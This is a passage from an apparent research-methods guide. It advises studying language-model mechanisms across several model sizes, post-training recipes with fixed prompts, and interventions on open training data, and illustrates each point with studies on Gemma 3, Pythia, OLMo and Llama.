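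2. *Size.* Test at least two sizes in each family. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) repeated a Qwen3 study of how models write and read stored information in Gemma 3. The features for writing and reading had causal scores of only 0.06 and 0.05 at 1 billion parameters, but 0.29 and 0.33 at 4 billion. A researcher who had tried only the smaller model would have reported a failure. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) used three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5, which helps to separate the effect of size from that of family.

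3. *Recipe.* Hold the base model fixed and vary the post-training, then do the reverse. OLMo 2 follows the Tülu 3 recipe with some changes, and Ai2 also applied Tülu 3 to Llama 3.1. If the Tülu version of Llama has a mechanism that OLMo 2 lacks, the base model is the likelier cause. If neither has it but Meta's instruction-tuned Llama does, Meta's post-training is. Prompts must stay fixed as well. Hou and Tang saw Olmo 3 7B Think concentrate more on one solution after DPO, but the recommended system prompt had also changed, and with the same prompt they found no clear effect of DPO.

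4. *Data.* Search the open model's training data for the kind of text suspected of causing the mechanism, then retrain with that text added or removed. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) moved from Qwen 3 to OLMo 3 because Alibaba had not released the data mix or the checkpoints after SFT. The researchers trained the OLMo 3 7B base on SFT answers rewritten to fit what the model knew. On one test, it was more factually accurate than every official post-trained checkpoint. Had only the official checkpoints been available, they might have concluded that this level of accuracy required DPO or RL.
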